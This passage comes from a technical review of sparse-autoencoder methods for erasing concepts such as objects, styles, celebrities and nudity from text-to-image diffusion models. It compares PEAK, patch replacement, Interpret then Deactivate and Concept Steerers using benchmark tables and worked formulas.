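PEAK, from August 2026, trains its SAE without concept labels. Users of an open model can simply switch off a separate SAE, and Jiang and colleagues wanted an erasure method without this weakness. They train the SAE once, freeze it, and use it to fine-tune the generator, which then runs without the SAE.

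The SAE is small, with 1,280 features for vectors of 1,280 numbers. In the first stage, Jiang and colleagues look for the target's features using matched prompts that differ only in the target concept. For nudity they used 100 pairs written by GPT-5.5. Let $Z_{t,f}$ be the average activation of feature $f$ at timestep $t$ over one set of prompts. Its importance for that set is

$$S_f = \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} Z_{t,f}\right)\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\mathbf{1}[f \in \text{top}_t]\right)$$

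Here $T$ is the number of timesteps, and $\text{top}_t$ contains the most active features at timestep $t$. A feature with an average activation of 0.8 that is in the top group at 90% of timesteps scores 0.72, while one with an average activation of 2 that is in the top group at only 10% of timesteps scores 0.2. PEAK selects features whose importance is above a chosen percentile for prompts with the concept but not for those without it. Unlike SAeUron, it uses the same features at all timesteps.

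In the second stage, a frozen copy of the generator starts from noise and takes one to eight denoising steps towards a picture of the target. The frozen copy and the copy in training then process the same half-finished latent, and the SAE encodes the activations of both. With $F$ the selected features and $\bar F$ all the others, the loss for one patch is

$$L = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} z_f^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|\bar F|}\sum_{f \in \bar F}\big(z_f - z_f^{\text{orig}}\big)^2$$

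The first term drives the target's features to zero, and the second keeps the others close to their original activations. Training takes 100 steps with $\lambda = 0.02$ and changes only the cross-attention layers.

Setting features to zero during generation barely worked for objects in SAeUron. It may work better here partly because fine-tuning can change the cross-attention layers throughout the U-Net, including those before the SAE's block. The generator can then stop producing the concept earlier, so later blocks have less to restore. Feature splitting may also be less severe in such a small SAE. For nudity, setting six features to zero during generation removed nearly all detections of the body parts concerned, even without fine-tuning.

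The ablations support both parts of the method. CLIPScore on COCO prompts was 26.63 for the original model, 26.46 with the full method, and 16.64 without the second term. The choice of features also matters, since fine-tuning against seven selected features almost eliminated nudity, while seven random features left it about as common as before. SAeUron's object results lack this random-feature control. Scoring features by activation strength or frequency alone worked nearly as well as the full scoring rule.

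Jiang and colleagues report no UnlearnCanvas results. They removed Snoopy and Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used CLIP to classify the pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which CLIP recognised the concept named in the prompt:

| Method | Snoopy (removed) | Other concepts | Van Gogh (removed) | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.75 | 94.16 | 95.00 | 79.83 |
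| UCE | 0.38 | 95.13 | 14.00 | 73.25 |
| PEAK | 0.00 | 94.84 | 13.67 | 81.58 |

For Snoopy, the closed-form eraser UCE is practically as good as PEAK. For Van Gogh, the difference in removal is one picture in 300, but PEAK retains other concepts better. PEAK also removed Mario almost completely, although the SAE's training prompts never mentioned him. A new target therefore does not always require a new SAE, but it does require another round of fine-tuning.

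The second term of the loss, called the preservation loss, covers only what the SAE encodes at one block on prompts for the target concept. The loss does not directly account for changes elsewhere in the network or on unrelated prompts, so this term protects less than its name suggests. One can inspect the features that guided the edit, but PEAK otherwise shares the drawback of other fine-tuning erasers.

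## Image damage from strong suppression, and replacing patches instead

SAeUron, SAEmnesia and G-SAE all suppress features during generation, and suppression strong enough to remove an object often ruins the picture. In *Look But Don't Touch*, Cassano and colleagues measured this damage and concluded that SAE features are good at detecting objects but poor at controlling them. They propose using the SAE only to find the patches that contain the object, then overwriting those patches with others from the same picture.

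### How far suppression pushes the activations

During training, each layer of the denoiser learns to process the activations that earlier layers normally produce. A large edit can create activations unlike any of these, and later layers may turn them into blobs or flat colour instead of a plausible background. When the concept to remove was horses, for example, both SAeUron and SAEmnesia failed to remove the animal fully at weak multipliers and produced severe artefacts at strong ones.

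To measure the shift, Cassano and colleagues generated a picture of each UnlearnCanvas object with and without suppression and compared the activation vectors at the edited block, both by their individual entries and by their lengths. The figures for both comparisons use the middle multiplier in each method's search range.

| SAE | Entries outside the original range | Lengths outside the original range | Artefact rate |
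|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

The last row uses Surkov and colleagues' SAE for block up.0.1. When no concept was removed, the artefact rate was 2% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1% for SDXL Turbo.

Suppression clearly pushes activations out of range and damages pictures, but the table is weaker evidence that the out-of-range activations cause the damage. Almost all of G-SAE's vectors have unusual lengths, yet it has the lowest artefact rate. The SDXL Turbo SAE has three times as many out-of-range entries as SAeUron, but its artefact rate is only four points higher. Unusual activations remain a plausible cause, but the amount of shift at one block is a poor predictor of how bad the pictures will look.

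Making an edit stronger can also damage more of the image without improving the intended change. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) steered image generators that use transformer denoisers by adding a single SAE feature inside a chosen region, with the strength set as a fraction of the typical vector length. In one example, raising the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 didn't make a dress match the description "red dress" any better, but it nearly doubled the change outside the dress. SAeUron's edits can be much larger. The earlier dog example moved a vector of length 100 by 62, which would be a strength of 0.62 on *D-Scope*'s scale.

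### Counting damaged pictures

The artefact rate comes from Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model that labels each picture good or bad. A picture is bad if it has a large blob that doesn't match the surrounding style, if it is mostly one flat colour, or if it shows a faint silhouette on a flat background. Abstract or noisy pictures count as good as long as their style is consistent, so the rate counts only gross damage.

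Cassano and colleagues had 18 people judge 150 of the pictures. By majority vote, these judges found artefacts in 90.7% of the SAEmnesia pictures, while Qwen2-VL detected them in only 39.5% of the same ones. In the unedited model's pictures, the judges found no artefacts and Qwen2-VL detected them in 10%. Qwen2-VL's rate therefore seems to understate the damage from suppression considerably.

Xiahou and colleagues also found severe damage when they reran SAeUron on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It removed the target from 97.4% of pictures, more than any of the other four methods they tested. But on prompts without the target, its FID relative to the original model's pictures was 266.78, while the other methods scored between 65 and 87. Generating only one picture per prompt probably raised all these FIDs. Xiahou and colleagues also developed a competing method, and they may not have run SAeUron at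 its best settings. In their test on SDXL Turbo with one step, SAeUron's FID was only 27.85, but it removed the target from just 43.68% of pictures.

*Look But Don't Touch* concerns SAEs, but other erasers have the same problem. *EGLOCE* (2026), which optimises the latent during generation, reports stronger removal but more visible artefacts with more optimisation steps. In Xiahou and colleagues' tests, ESD appeared to remove parachutes from 82.8% of SDXL Turbo's four-step pictures, but when they looked at the pictures, they found dense, abstract, cartoonish images.

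Unlearning accuracy (UA) counts all such pictures as successes. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) criticises an earlier benchmark for scoring removal and retention but not image quality. According to *TILDE* (2026), classifier accuracy can also drop even when a person would still clearly recognise the concept.

### How patch replacement works

Cassano and colleagues call their method patch embedding replacement (PER). At each timestep, it does three things:

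1. **Detect.** The SAE encodes every patch. A patch counts as containing the object if at least one of the object's selected features exceeds its average activation over the example pictures. This is the same threshold as in SAeUron.
2. **Widen.** The method also marks every patch within a distance of one patch from a detected one, because traces of the object spread to its neighbours.
3. **Replace.** For each marked patch, the method picks an unmarked patch at random from the same grid and copies its entire vector.

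If $M$ is the set of marked patches, the vector at patch $p$ becomes

$$x_p' = \begin{cases} x_q, \quad q \text{ drawn at random from the patches outside } M & \text{if } p \in M \\ x_p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a horse covers a rectangle of 6 by 8 patches in the middle of a 16 by 16 grid. The method detects these 48 patches, then widens the rectangle by one patch on each side to 8 by 10, or 80 patches. It then fills those 80 patches with vectors drawn from the other 176.

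Replacing patches avoids several problems with suppression. It discards the whole vector, including the reconstruction error and the unselected features, which suppression leaves in place. A single active feature is enough to mark a patch, so it matters less if the SAE has split the concept of a horse across many features. The copied vectors come from the same image and timestep, so their style and noise level match the rest of the image.

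Detection runs again at every timestep, so the mask can follow an object that starts to form somewhere else, unlike the fixed region in the headphones edit. Replacement also needs no multiplier, which avoids testing six to nine values per object, depending on the SAE, but someone still has to choose the features.

The copied vectors are individually normal but may be arranged abnormally, with a patch of sky surrounded by grass, for example. Cassano and colleagues found that the replacement vectors had nearly the same distribution as all the vectors in the picture, but this comparison ignores their positions. Judging by the pictures, the later layers seem to work well despite the disorder.

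### Results on UnlearnCanvas

The table compares suppression with replacement for the same three SAEs, in per cent. The last column combines UA with the artefact rate. If SAeUron leaves the object unrecognised in 87 of 100 pictures and damages 57, at most 13 of the 43 undamaged pictures still show the object, so 30 to 43 are both undamaged and free of it. This assumes that the two rates apply to the same pictures.

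| Method | UA | IRA | CRA | Artefact rate | Undamaged and object unrecognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 57.0 | 30–43 |
| SAeUron with replacement | 85.37 | 81.14 | 86.55 | 16.3 | 69–84 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.65 | 91.39 | 88.48 | 49.8 | 45–50 |
| SAEmnesia with replacement | 91.37 | 91.92 | 97.97 | 15.5 | 76–85 |
| G-SAE | 78.14 | 96.14 | 95.56 | 43.1 | 35–57 |
| G-SAE with replacement | 94.02 | 96.11 | 95.87 | 22.5 | 72–78 |

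Suppression looks much worse by this measure than by UA alone. At best, about half of the pictures from SAeUron and SAEmnesia are acceptable. Replacing patches raises the share to at least two thirds for all three SAEs, although it slightly lowers UA for SAeUron and SAEmnesia.

Replacement also improves style retention (CRA) for SAeUron and SAEmnesia, as expected if the copied patches preserve the picture's style. However, the gain for SAeUron is measured against the low scores from Cassano and colleagues' rerun. Even with replacement, SAeUron retains fewer styles and other objects than in its published results.

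Pictures of objects that should stay unchanged also improved. Their FID fell from 50.56 to 34.88 with SAeUron, from 40.82 to 33.35 with SAEmnesia, and from 39.38 to 36.19 with G-SAE.

In a second human study, 26 people compared 47 pairs of SAEmnesia's pictures, each with one picture made with replacement and one without. They preferred replacement in 885 of 1,183 judgments and ordinary suppression in 42. The headline figure of 95.5% in favour of replacement excludes the 256 ties. In 231 of those ties, about a fifth of all judgments, participants rated both pictures bad.

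The averages also hide large differences between objects. For SAeUron, replacement changed the artefact rate as follows:

| Object | Suppression | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 98.0% | 3.9% |
| Bears | 74.5% | 5.9% |
| Cats | 88.2% | 27.5% |
| Dogs | 56.9% | 52.9% |
| Humans | 31.4% | 31.4% |

The percentages are consistent with 51 pictures per object, so the improvement for dogs amounts to two pictures. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the SAE detects each object. Missed patches alone cannot explain the result for humans, because about 2% of pictures should have artefacts when the method leaves them unchanged. It seems more likely that the features mark the wrong patches, or so many that few good ones remain to copy.

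### The effect of widening the mask

When patches are replaced without widening, SAeUron's UA falls from 85.37% to 49.12%, while its retention improves to 95.57% for other objects and 97.95% for styles. SAEmnesia's UA falls from 91.37% to 77.84%. Widening makes little difference for G-SAE, whose UA is 93.33% without it and 94.02% with it.

Adding a border to SAeUron's masks raises UA by 36 points, so the masks must miss some of what matters for unlearning. This qualifies the claim that SAE features detect objects well. In the example pictures, the masks are scattered early in generation but fit the object closely later on. Detection appears to be more complete in the SAE that had a feature reserved for each object before training.

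Widening by two patches instead of one brings little further benefit. UA rises to 88.82% for SAeUron and 93.92% for SAEmnesia, but SAEmnesia's retention of other objects drops from 91.92% to 85.16%. G-SAE's retention drops from 96.11% to 84.61%, and its UA also falls slightly.

Copying the nearest unmarked patch might seem better than copying a random one, since it should match its surroundings. In a test with SAEmnesia, however, it lowered UA from 77.84% to 59.51%, probably because patches next to the object still contain traces of it. (The test lists these figures under a border of one patch, but the results for random copying are identical to those given elsewhere for no border.)

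### The test on SDXL Turbo

On SDXL Turbo, neither method removed objects. UA was 13.92% with suppression and 14.41% with replacement. The classifier also failed to recognise about 14% of the objects that were meant to stay, so UA would be about the same with no removal.

Replacing patches reduced the artefact rate from 61% to 8%. Cassano and colleagues average the accuracy scores and the share of undamaged pictures, and this average rose from 46.15% to 64.16%. Nearly all of the increase comes from cleaner pictures that still contain the object. A method can score well on such an average without removing anything, just as it can score well on UA by ruining the picture.

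The choice of block may explain the failure. The test used up.0.1, which mostly affects colour and texture, according to Surkov and colleagues. Features there may respond to an object that earlier blocks have already placed in the picture. Two minus signs also cancel out in the published suppression formula for this test, which would strengthen the concept. This is probably a misprint, since G-SAE uses the same formula and removes most objects.

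### How far the case against suppression goes

The measurements cover objects, which need strong multipliers. SAeUron's style edits are much weaker and may well stay close to the normal range. The description "poor controls" therefore fits SAE features when they are used to remove objects from these models with the multipliers tested, but it is too broad for SAE features in general.

Unlike suppression, replacement both keeps each vector within the normal range and discards all its information about the object. One could separate these effects by suppressing the features and then scaling each vector back to its original length. If the artefacts disappeared, vector length would be the main problem, and rescaling might be enough to fix it.

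One comparison suggests that removing a concept does not depend on realistic activations. When Cassano and colleagues replaced the detected patches with Gaussian noise, without widening, the average of SAEmnesia's three accuracy scores was 89.86%, compared with 90.95% for patches copied from the picture. The scores barely changed even though the denoiser would not normally produce noise at that point. Measuring the artefact rate with noise would better test whether realistic replacements matter.

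Language models show a similar gap between detecting concepts and controlling them. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used labelled examples to select SAE features, which raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 (0.5 is guessing) but barely changed the steering score, which went from 0.165 to 0.157 out of 2. Cassano and colleagues cite this benchmark as evidence that SAEs excel at detection, but several simpler supervised methods did better. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later brought SAE steering close to a fine-tuning baseline by labelling features with a supervised method and tuning the strength for each one. Prompting still worked better, and they call feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage".

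### Where replacement breaks down

Replacement needs patches without the concept. If a close-up of a face fills 230 of 256 patches, only 26 remain to replace the other 230. If the SAE marks every patch as containing the concept, the method uses Gaussian noise instead. Cassano and colleagues describe this as rare, but it would be common for concepts that take up most of the picture, such as a sea or a forest.

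Styles are even harder to remove by replacing patches, because a style usually affects every part of a picture and the SAE may mark only some of those parts. In a picture of a dog in the "Bricks" style, SAeUron's features mostly mark the background, so replacement would copy pieces of the dog over it. Cassano and colleagues tested objects and nudity, but not styles.

Patches that the SAE misses keep their part of the object, and the method may also copy them into the patches it replaces. Suppose a dog covers 60 of 256 patches and the SAE detects 40. Without widening, 20 of the 216 patches available for copying contain parts of the dog, so about four of the 40 replaced patches would contain part of the dog again. Widening helps if the missed patches are next to detected ones, but not if the SAE misses a second dog entirely.

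Replacement also deletes anything else in the object's patches. Removing the horse from a picture of a rider would probably remove the rider's legs too, and the border of one patch makes the loss larger. Suppression, by contrast, is meant to change only the horse's features. The UnlearnCanvas results don't show which method handles such a picture better, because each prompt names a single object and a style.

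## Removing concepts in the text encoder

The methods described so far edit the denoiser, where a suppressed concept can return through blocks that the SAE does not cover. An SAE can instead edit the encoded prompt before the denoiser starts. Every cross-attention layer uses the encoded prompt at every timestep, so a single edit affects every layer and timestep.

Two methods from early 2025 use sparse autoencoder features to remove concepts in the text encoder. Interpret then Deactivate (ItD) looks for features that activate only for the target concept, and suppresses them when a prompt seems to contain the target. Concept Steerers subtracts a concept's features from the encoding of every prompt.

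### Interpret then Deactivate: finding features that only the target uses

Tian and colleagues give several reasons for having ItD work in the text encoder. The denoiser runs dozens of times per picture, so even a small change to it can have unexpected effects. Many erasers that edit the denoiser mainly change how its cross-attention layers process the text. Earlier work had also found that removal in the text encoder resists attacks best. Finally, Tian and colleagues argue that removing a concept from the encoded prompt is enough to keep it out of the picture, which assumes that the concept enters through the prompt.

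The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 12 transformer blocks, numbered 0 to 11. ItD's SAE takes the output of block 8 (the residual stream at that point), a 768-dimensional vector for each token. The SAE has 524,288 features, of which 64 are active per token. Smaller SAEs, with as few as 32,768 features, were worse at distinguishing target prompts from others. The training texts were 200 celebrity names in 100 sentence templates each, 200 artist names in 35 templates each, and 30,000 COCO captions.

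To find a concept's features, ItD encodes each token of its name and takes each feature's highest activation over these tokens. The features with the highest values form the set $F_C$. ItD does the same for every concept on a list $R$ of concepts to keep, and then removes their features from the target's set:

$$\hat F_{\text{target}} = F_{\text{target}} \setminus \bigcup_{r \in R} F_r$$

Tian and colleagues give the example of "nudity" and "person", which both involve the human body. Suppose that ItD takes the top four features of each:

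- "nudity": bare skin, human body, reclining pose, erotic mood
- "person": human body, face, clothing, standing figure

The subtraction takes "human body" off the first list and leaves three features to suppress, so ordinary pictures of people should not get worse. If the list of concepts to keep also contains "a swimmer on a beach", and "bare skin" is one of that concept's top features, only two features are left. A longer list of concepts to keep protects more of them but may leave too few features to remove the target.

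The same problem arises with names, as in an experiment that removes Jennifer Aniston and keeps Jennifer Connelly. ItD can't use any feature of the token "Jennifer" that ranks high for both names, so it has to rely on the features of "Aniston".

A shared feature need not be all or nothing. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, whose SAE also appears to sit in the text encoder, delete the target's features from a vector, encode the result again and note which other features changed most. They then take the vector $d$ that they would otherwise subtract and strip out the part that lies along the decoder directions of those other features. For a single protected direction $q$ of length 1, this gives

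$$d^* = d - (q \cdot d)\,q$$

With $d = (3,\ 1)$ and $q = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, the result is $(1.44,\ -1.08)$, and subtracting any multiple of it leaves the measurement along $q$ unchanged. The new vector is also shorter than $d$, which may be why Shi and colleagues multiply it by three before subtracting it. They report an FID of 1.15 with this projection and 16.64 with plain suppression. The comparison is weak because all the scores for plain suppression match those the paper reports for an earlier erasure method. The two FID values also probably use different reference images, since even unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores about 14 against real photographs.

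ItD multiplies the activations of the selected features by a constant $\gamma$. In example pictures, $\gamma = -2$ was enough to remove celebrities and styles. The decoder's reconstruction then replaces the original vector. Unlike SAeUron, ItD does not add the reconstruction error back, so the SAE slightly alters every prompt it processes, even those without the target.

### The reconstruction-error gate

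To avoid this damage, Tian and colleagues use the SAE only on prompts that seem to contain a target. A gate compares the squared error between the original vector and the SAE's output, $\lVert e - \hat e \rVert^2$, to a threshold. If it detects no target, it passes on the original vector $e$ unchanged.

The published formula assigns 1 to errors below the threshold and 0 to the rest, without defining either value. If 1 means "contains a target", target prompts would have the smaller errors, but the paper does not explain why they should. The experiments suggest that target prompts have the larger errors, because the gate becomes more accurate as $\gamma$ becomes more negative. This could not happen unless $\hat e$ is the output after suppression. The ordinary reconstruction error would also be a poor way to separate the celebrities to remove from those to keep, because the SAE's training data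 made no distinction between them.

Target prompts should therefore have larger errors. For example, if a target feature has an activation of 5 and a decoder direction of length 1, setting $\gamma = -2$ changes the activation to $-10$. This moves the vector by 15 and adds about 225 to the squared error. If the squared error without suppression is 20, a target prompt has an error of about 245, while a prompt that does not activate the feature still has an error of 20. Any threshold between these values separates the two prompts. The formula is therefore correct if 1 means "no target", but its inequality is reversed if 1 means "target".

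In an ablation study, Tian and colleagues set the threshold so that the gate flagged every target prompt. With $\gamma$ below $-2$, the gate still let through more than 95% of 10,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by Stable Diffusion users. These prompts are the hardest test because they were not in the SAE's training data.

### Results for celebrities, styles and unrelated prompts

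In the first main experiment, Tian and colleagues removed 50 celebrities at once and generated 25 pictures of each from prompts containing the name. They used a celebrity detector to count how many were still recognisable. The table also includes MACE and CPE, two erasers that train an extra module for each target.

| Method | Removed celebrities recognised | 100 other celebrities recognised | FID on DiffusionDB prompts |
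|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 7.30% | 10.39% | 9.46 |
| MACE | 3.29% | 84.64% | 11.10 |
| CPE | 0.37% | 88.26% | 4.18 |
| ItD | 0.00% | 89.12% | 0.91 |

The FID values appear to measure distance from the unmodified model's images, so zero would mean no change. ItD has the best result in every column.

When ItD removed 100 artistic styles, the only measure of removal was CLIPScore, which fell from 29.72 to 19.88 on prompts for those styles. CPE's score was similar, at 20.67. On DiffusionDB prompts, ItD's FID was 1.07 and CPE's was 5.72. A low CLIPScore does not show that only the style was removed. In some of ItD's example pictures, a prompt for a removed style produced a photograph of a person, although the original picture had no people. Perhaps the encoder still represented the artist's name as that of a person to depict.

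The good retention comes mostly from the gate. ItD and the unmodified model both score exactly 89.12% on the 100 other celebrities, and their CLIPScores for the kept celebrities and styles match to the last digit. Kernel inception distance, another measure of the distance between the two sets of pictures, is zero. Replacing the prompt's vectors with reconstructions would have changed the pictures at least slightly, so the gate must have let these prompts through unchanged.

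The choice of features contributes indirectly. If the selected features were often active on normal prompts, those prompts would also have large errors, and the gate would fail. But Tian and colleagues report no images made without the gate, so it is unclear how well the selected features alone would preserve other concepts. When they removed nudity, CLIPScore on COCO captions fell from 31.02 to 30.42, which suggests that the gate passes fewer normal prompts when the concept is broader.

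Adding the reconstruction error back, as SAeUron does, would be a simple alternative. A gate would then matter only for normal prompts that activate some of the selected features. Adding the error back would also help with mixed prompts, such as one that names both a removed and a kept celebrity. The gate has to treat this as a target prompt, and the SAE then alters the words for both people. The celebrity test prompts name only one person each, so they don't test this case.

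The kept celebrities were also an easy test of retention, because their names appeared both in the SAE's training data and on the list of concepts to keep. The DiffusionDB results are better evidence for retention in general.

### Concept Steerers: subtracting a prompt from a prompt

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, need no list of concepts to keep. The user describes the concept in a short prompt, such as "winter". The text encoder turns it into vectors $x_C$, the SAE's encoder turns these into feature activations, and the decoder turns the activations into an edit to the main prompt's vectors $x$:

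$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \lambda\, W_{\text{dec}}\, \text{Enc}(x_C)$$

A negative strength $\lambda$ steers away from the concept and a positive one towards it. If "winter" activates a snow feature at 4 and a bare-branches feature at 2, then $\lambda = -0.5$ subtracts 2 times the snow direction and 1 times the bare-branches direction, even if the main prompt is about a kitchen. The vectors are added token by token, so the third vector of the concept prompt changes the third token of the main prompt, whatever word that is.

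During training, the SAE keeps only 32 or 64 features active per token. Kim and Ghadiyaram drop this TopK limit when they steer, because it discarded information needed for image quality and concept removal. The edit may therefore combine far more features than a person could easily inspect.

One could also try to remove a concept without an SAE, by subtracting the concept prompt's own vector. The SAE's edit is that vector minus the SAE's bias term and reconstruction error. Kim and Ghadiyaram tried the plain vector, the vector minus only the bias, and the vector minus only the error. All three removed the concept less completely than the SAE's edit or damaged the picture, although the evidence consists of example pictures.

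They tried the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL Turbo and Flux.1-dev, training new SAEs for each. SDXL Turbo has two text encoders and needed an SAE in both. For Flux, they used its T5-XXL encoder, a large language model. The user sets the strength by hand. For nudity, $-0.5$ worked better than weaker values, and prompts designed to defeat erasers needed $-0.7$.

For styles and objects, there are example pictures but no removal scores. The SAE for styles was trained on about 4,000 prompts that ChatGPT wrote for 40 photographic styles. Steering towards "minimalist" emptied a landscape, and steering away from it filled the scene with detail, so a negative strength can produce the opposite of a style instead of a neutral picture. On SDXL Turbo, "winter" took the leaves off a tree, "full shot" turned a close-up of a dog into a view of its whole body, and "a blue car" recoloured a car. These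 examples show that the directions have the intended meaning, but most of them add or change an attribute, so they provide little evidence about whether the method can remove an object that the prompt names.

Strong settings can also change things that should stay the same. In the winter example, the design of the bench beside the tree changed. At the strength used to remove nudity, the damage to ordinary pictures seems small. Kim and Ghadiyaram showed 22 participants pairs of harmless pictures, one with the edit and one without. Participants chose the edited picture in 44.7% of cases and the original in 44.9%.

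A fixed strength has an obvious drawback, since it changes a prompt about the target and an unrelated prompt by the same amount. Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, also object that raising it often does little up to a point and then abruptly ruins the picture. Their own edit first measures how much of the target is present. Let $\mu_t$ be the average feature activations at token position $t$ on prompts without the target, and $\hat d_t$ a direction of length 1 pointing from there to the average on prompts with it. The edit is

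$$\alpha_t = \max\big((z_t - \mu_t)\cdot \hat d_t,\ 0\big), \qquad z_t' = z_t - s\,\alpha_t\,\hat d_t, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

If a single feature for "Obama" has an average activation of 1 on other prompts and a new prompt activates it at 5, then $\alpha_t$ is 4, and full strength ($s = 1$) brings the activation back to 1. If the new prompt activates it at only 0.5, the edit changes nothing. Unlike a large negative multiplier, the edit cannot overshoot.

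Shivam and colleagues tested this on eight celebrities, checking whether the model could still generate related people, such as Joe Biden after the removal of Barack Obama. They report a better balance between removal and retention than Concept Steerers, SAeUron, ESD and UCE, using a measure they designed. They average separately at each token position, and their prompts put the name in similar places, so the edit might not fully apply to a prompt with the name elsewhere.

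### Text encoder or denoiser?

Removing concepts takes fewer resources in the text encoder than elsewhere in the model. ItD's SAE for celebrities and styles took 56 minutes to train on one H100 graphics card. Cywiński and Deja needed more than a day for each SAE in their benchmark experiments, though on a much slower card. Training an SAE for the text encoder requires no pictures, and Tian and colleagues computed their training vectors as they went, so they didn't need to store them. During generation, ItD runs once per prompt and takes 0.22% of the total time, however many concepts it removes. SAeUron adds 1.92%. Concept Steerers adds more than either, raising the time per picture from 3.02 to 3.16 seconds.

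ItD's overhead is mainly memory. With 524,288 features, its SAE has about 805 million weights, or 3.2 gigabytes at four bytes each, compared with 0.2 gigabytes for SAeUron. Fine-tuning the text encoder avoids this overhead. *TEA* (2026) trains the encoder until the denoiser responds to prompts for the target as it does to harmless ones, and generation takes no extra time.

Work on one text encoder may also be reusable in other image generators, because many generators use the same few encoders. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) introduces HiRM, which changes the weights of the encoder's first block. The edited encoder also worked in Flux and in customised diffusion models. Kim and Ghadiyaram point out that an SAE could, in principle, be reused across generators in the same way. However, a generator with several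 encoders may need an SAE for each.

The main weakness of removing concepts in the text encoder is that it depends on the prompt's wording. The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025) concludes that methods relying on the encoded prompt have limited control over which part of the image they affect and over different ways of expressing a concept. ItD chooses its features from the tokens of a name, and its celebrity results show that it works when the prompt contains that name. They don't show whether it would also work for Barack Obama if the prompt said "the 44th president of the United States". An SAE in the denoiser can respond to the face as it forms, however the person is described in the prompt.

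Some concepts appear in images even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew both the Eiffel Tower and the Arc de Triomphe when prompted for a musician playing "in front of a landmark of Paris". The prompt "model, an oil painting" produced a nude about 13% of the time. If somebody has removed the Eiffel Tower with ItD, the landmark prompt may not activate the tower's features. The gate would then pass the prompt unchanged, and the denoiser could still draw the tower. Concept Steerers is more likely to prevent this because it edits every prompt, but that includes harmless ones.

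SAEs in the denoiser do not depend on the prompt in this way, since their features can identify an object even in the unconditional pass. But erasing a concept in the denoiser can still fail. In another example from *Erasing with Precision*, SPM, an eraser that adds small modules to the denoiser, had removed Van Gogh's style, but the prompt "a painting of starry night" brought it back.

An eraser could also act on both the text encoder and the denoiser, using the first to handle explicit requests and the second to remove the concept if it still appears. HiRM worked better when combined with erasers that edit the denoiser. Kim and Ghadiyaram propose steering the denoiser's activations next, since the encoded prompt leaves out what the model knows about images.

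## Removing nudity and other unsafe content

Researchers have tested SAEs for removing nudity in both the denoiser and the text encoder, mostly with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the 4,703 prompts in the I2P benchmark. With the best of these methods, a detector finds very few exposed body parts in the generated images. However, the count can also be low because the images are ruined. SAeUron also did not reduce hate, harassment or violence.

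### Finding the features for nudity

Cywiński and Deja used two prompts for nudity, "naked man" and "naked woman", compared with 80 for each object in UnlearnCanvas. They trained an SAE on block up.1.1 using these two prompts and 30,000 COCO captions. They then used their usual score to select features that are strongly active for the two prompts but not for a subset of the captions.

If each prompt produced one training picture, only about 25,600 of the 384 million training vectors came from the nudity prompts. The SAE still learned usable features, but SAeUron has to suppress 205 of them to remove nudity, compared with at most 30 to remove an object.

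Some of the 205 features may have little to do with nudity. A picture of a "naked man" probably shows one large figure, while COCO captions mostly describe busier everyday scenes, so a feature for portraits could get a high score. Adding "clothed man" and "clothed woman" to the comparison prompts would lower the score of such features. For PEAK, Jiang and colleagues used prompt pairs that differ only in nudity, and suppressing six features was enough, though their SAE was also much smaller.

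SAEmnesia, which trains one feature per concept, used the same captions and the same two extra prompts. Suppressing its single nudity feature with a multiplier of $-49$ left 47 detections, while suppressing two features with a multiplier of $-600$ left 9. Cassano and colleagues suggest that the single feature was weak because the training data contained so little nudity. Both multipliers are far larger in magnitude than SAEmnesia's average of $-6.6$ for objects. This may be partly because the formula also multiplies by the feature's mean activation, which could be small for a concept with so few examples.

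### How many exposed body parts remain

The table compares the SAE methods with four other erasers, including AdvUnlearn, which fine-tunes the text encoder using adversarial prompts. NudeNet counts body parts in the images, with a confidence threshold of 0.6. These counts include armpits, bellies, feet and male chests, so a separate column gives only female breasts, buttocks and genitalia. CLIPScore and FID use COCO captions, so they measure the effect on ordinary pictures.

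| Method | All detections | Breasts (female), buttocks, genitalia | CLIPScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 743 | 320 | 31.34 | 14.04 |
| SAeUron | 18 | 8 | 30.89 | 14.37 |
| SAEmnesia, one feature | 47 | 16 | 30.98 | 14.72 |
| SAEmnesia, two features | 9 | 5 | 30.98 | 14.72 |
| Interpret then Deactivate | 18 | 13 | 30.42 | 14.64 |
| AdvUnlearn | 28 | 2 | 28.14 | 17.18 |
| CPE | 40 | 11 | 31.19 | 13.89 |
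| MACE | 111 | 25 | 29.41 | 13.42 |
| ESD-u | 123 | 34 | 30.21 | 15.10 |

SAeUron removes about 98% of all detections, with only small changes in CLIPScore and FID. But more than half of the unmodified model's detections are armpits, bellies and feet, which also appear in pictures of people in swimwear. AdvUnlearn leaves 2 detections of the body parts that matter most, fewer than any SAE method in the table, but it also has the lowest CLIPScore, so its ordinary pictures are worse.

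Differences of a few detections mean little, because the tables give one count per method and don't show the variation between repeated runs. Cywiński and Deja list the same counts as Tian and colleagues for several other erasers, including those for individual body parts, so both groups probably copied these from earlier work instead of running every method themselves. The published body-part counts for AdvUnlearn and MACE add up to 23 and 109, but the listed totals are 28 and 111.

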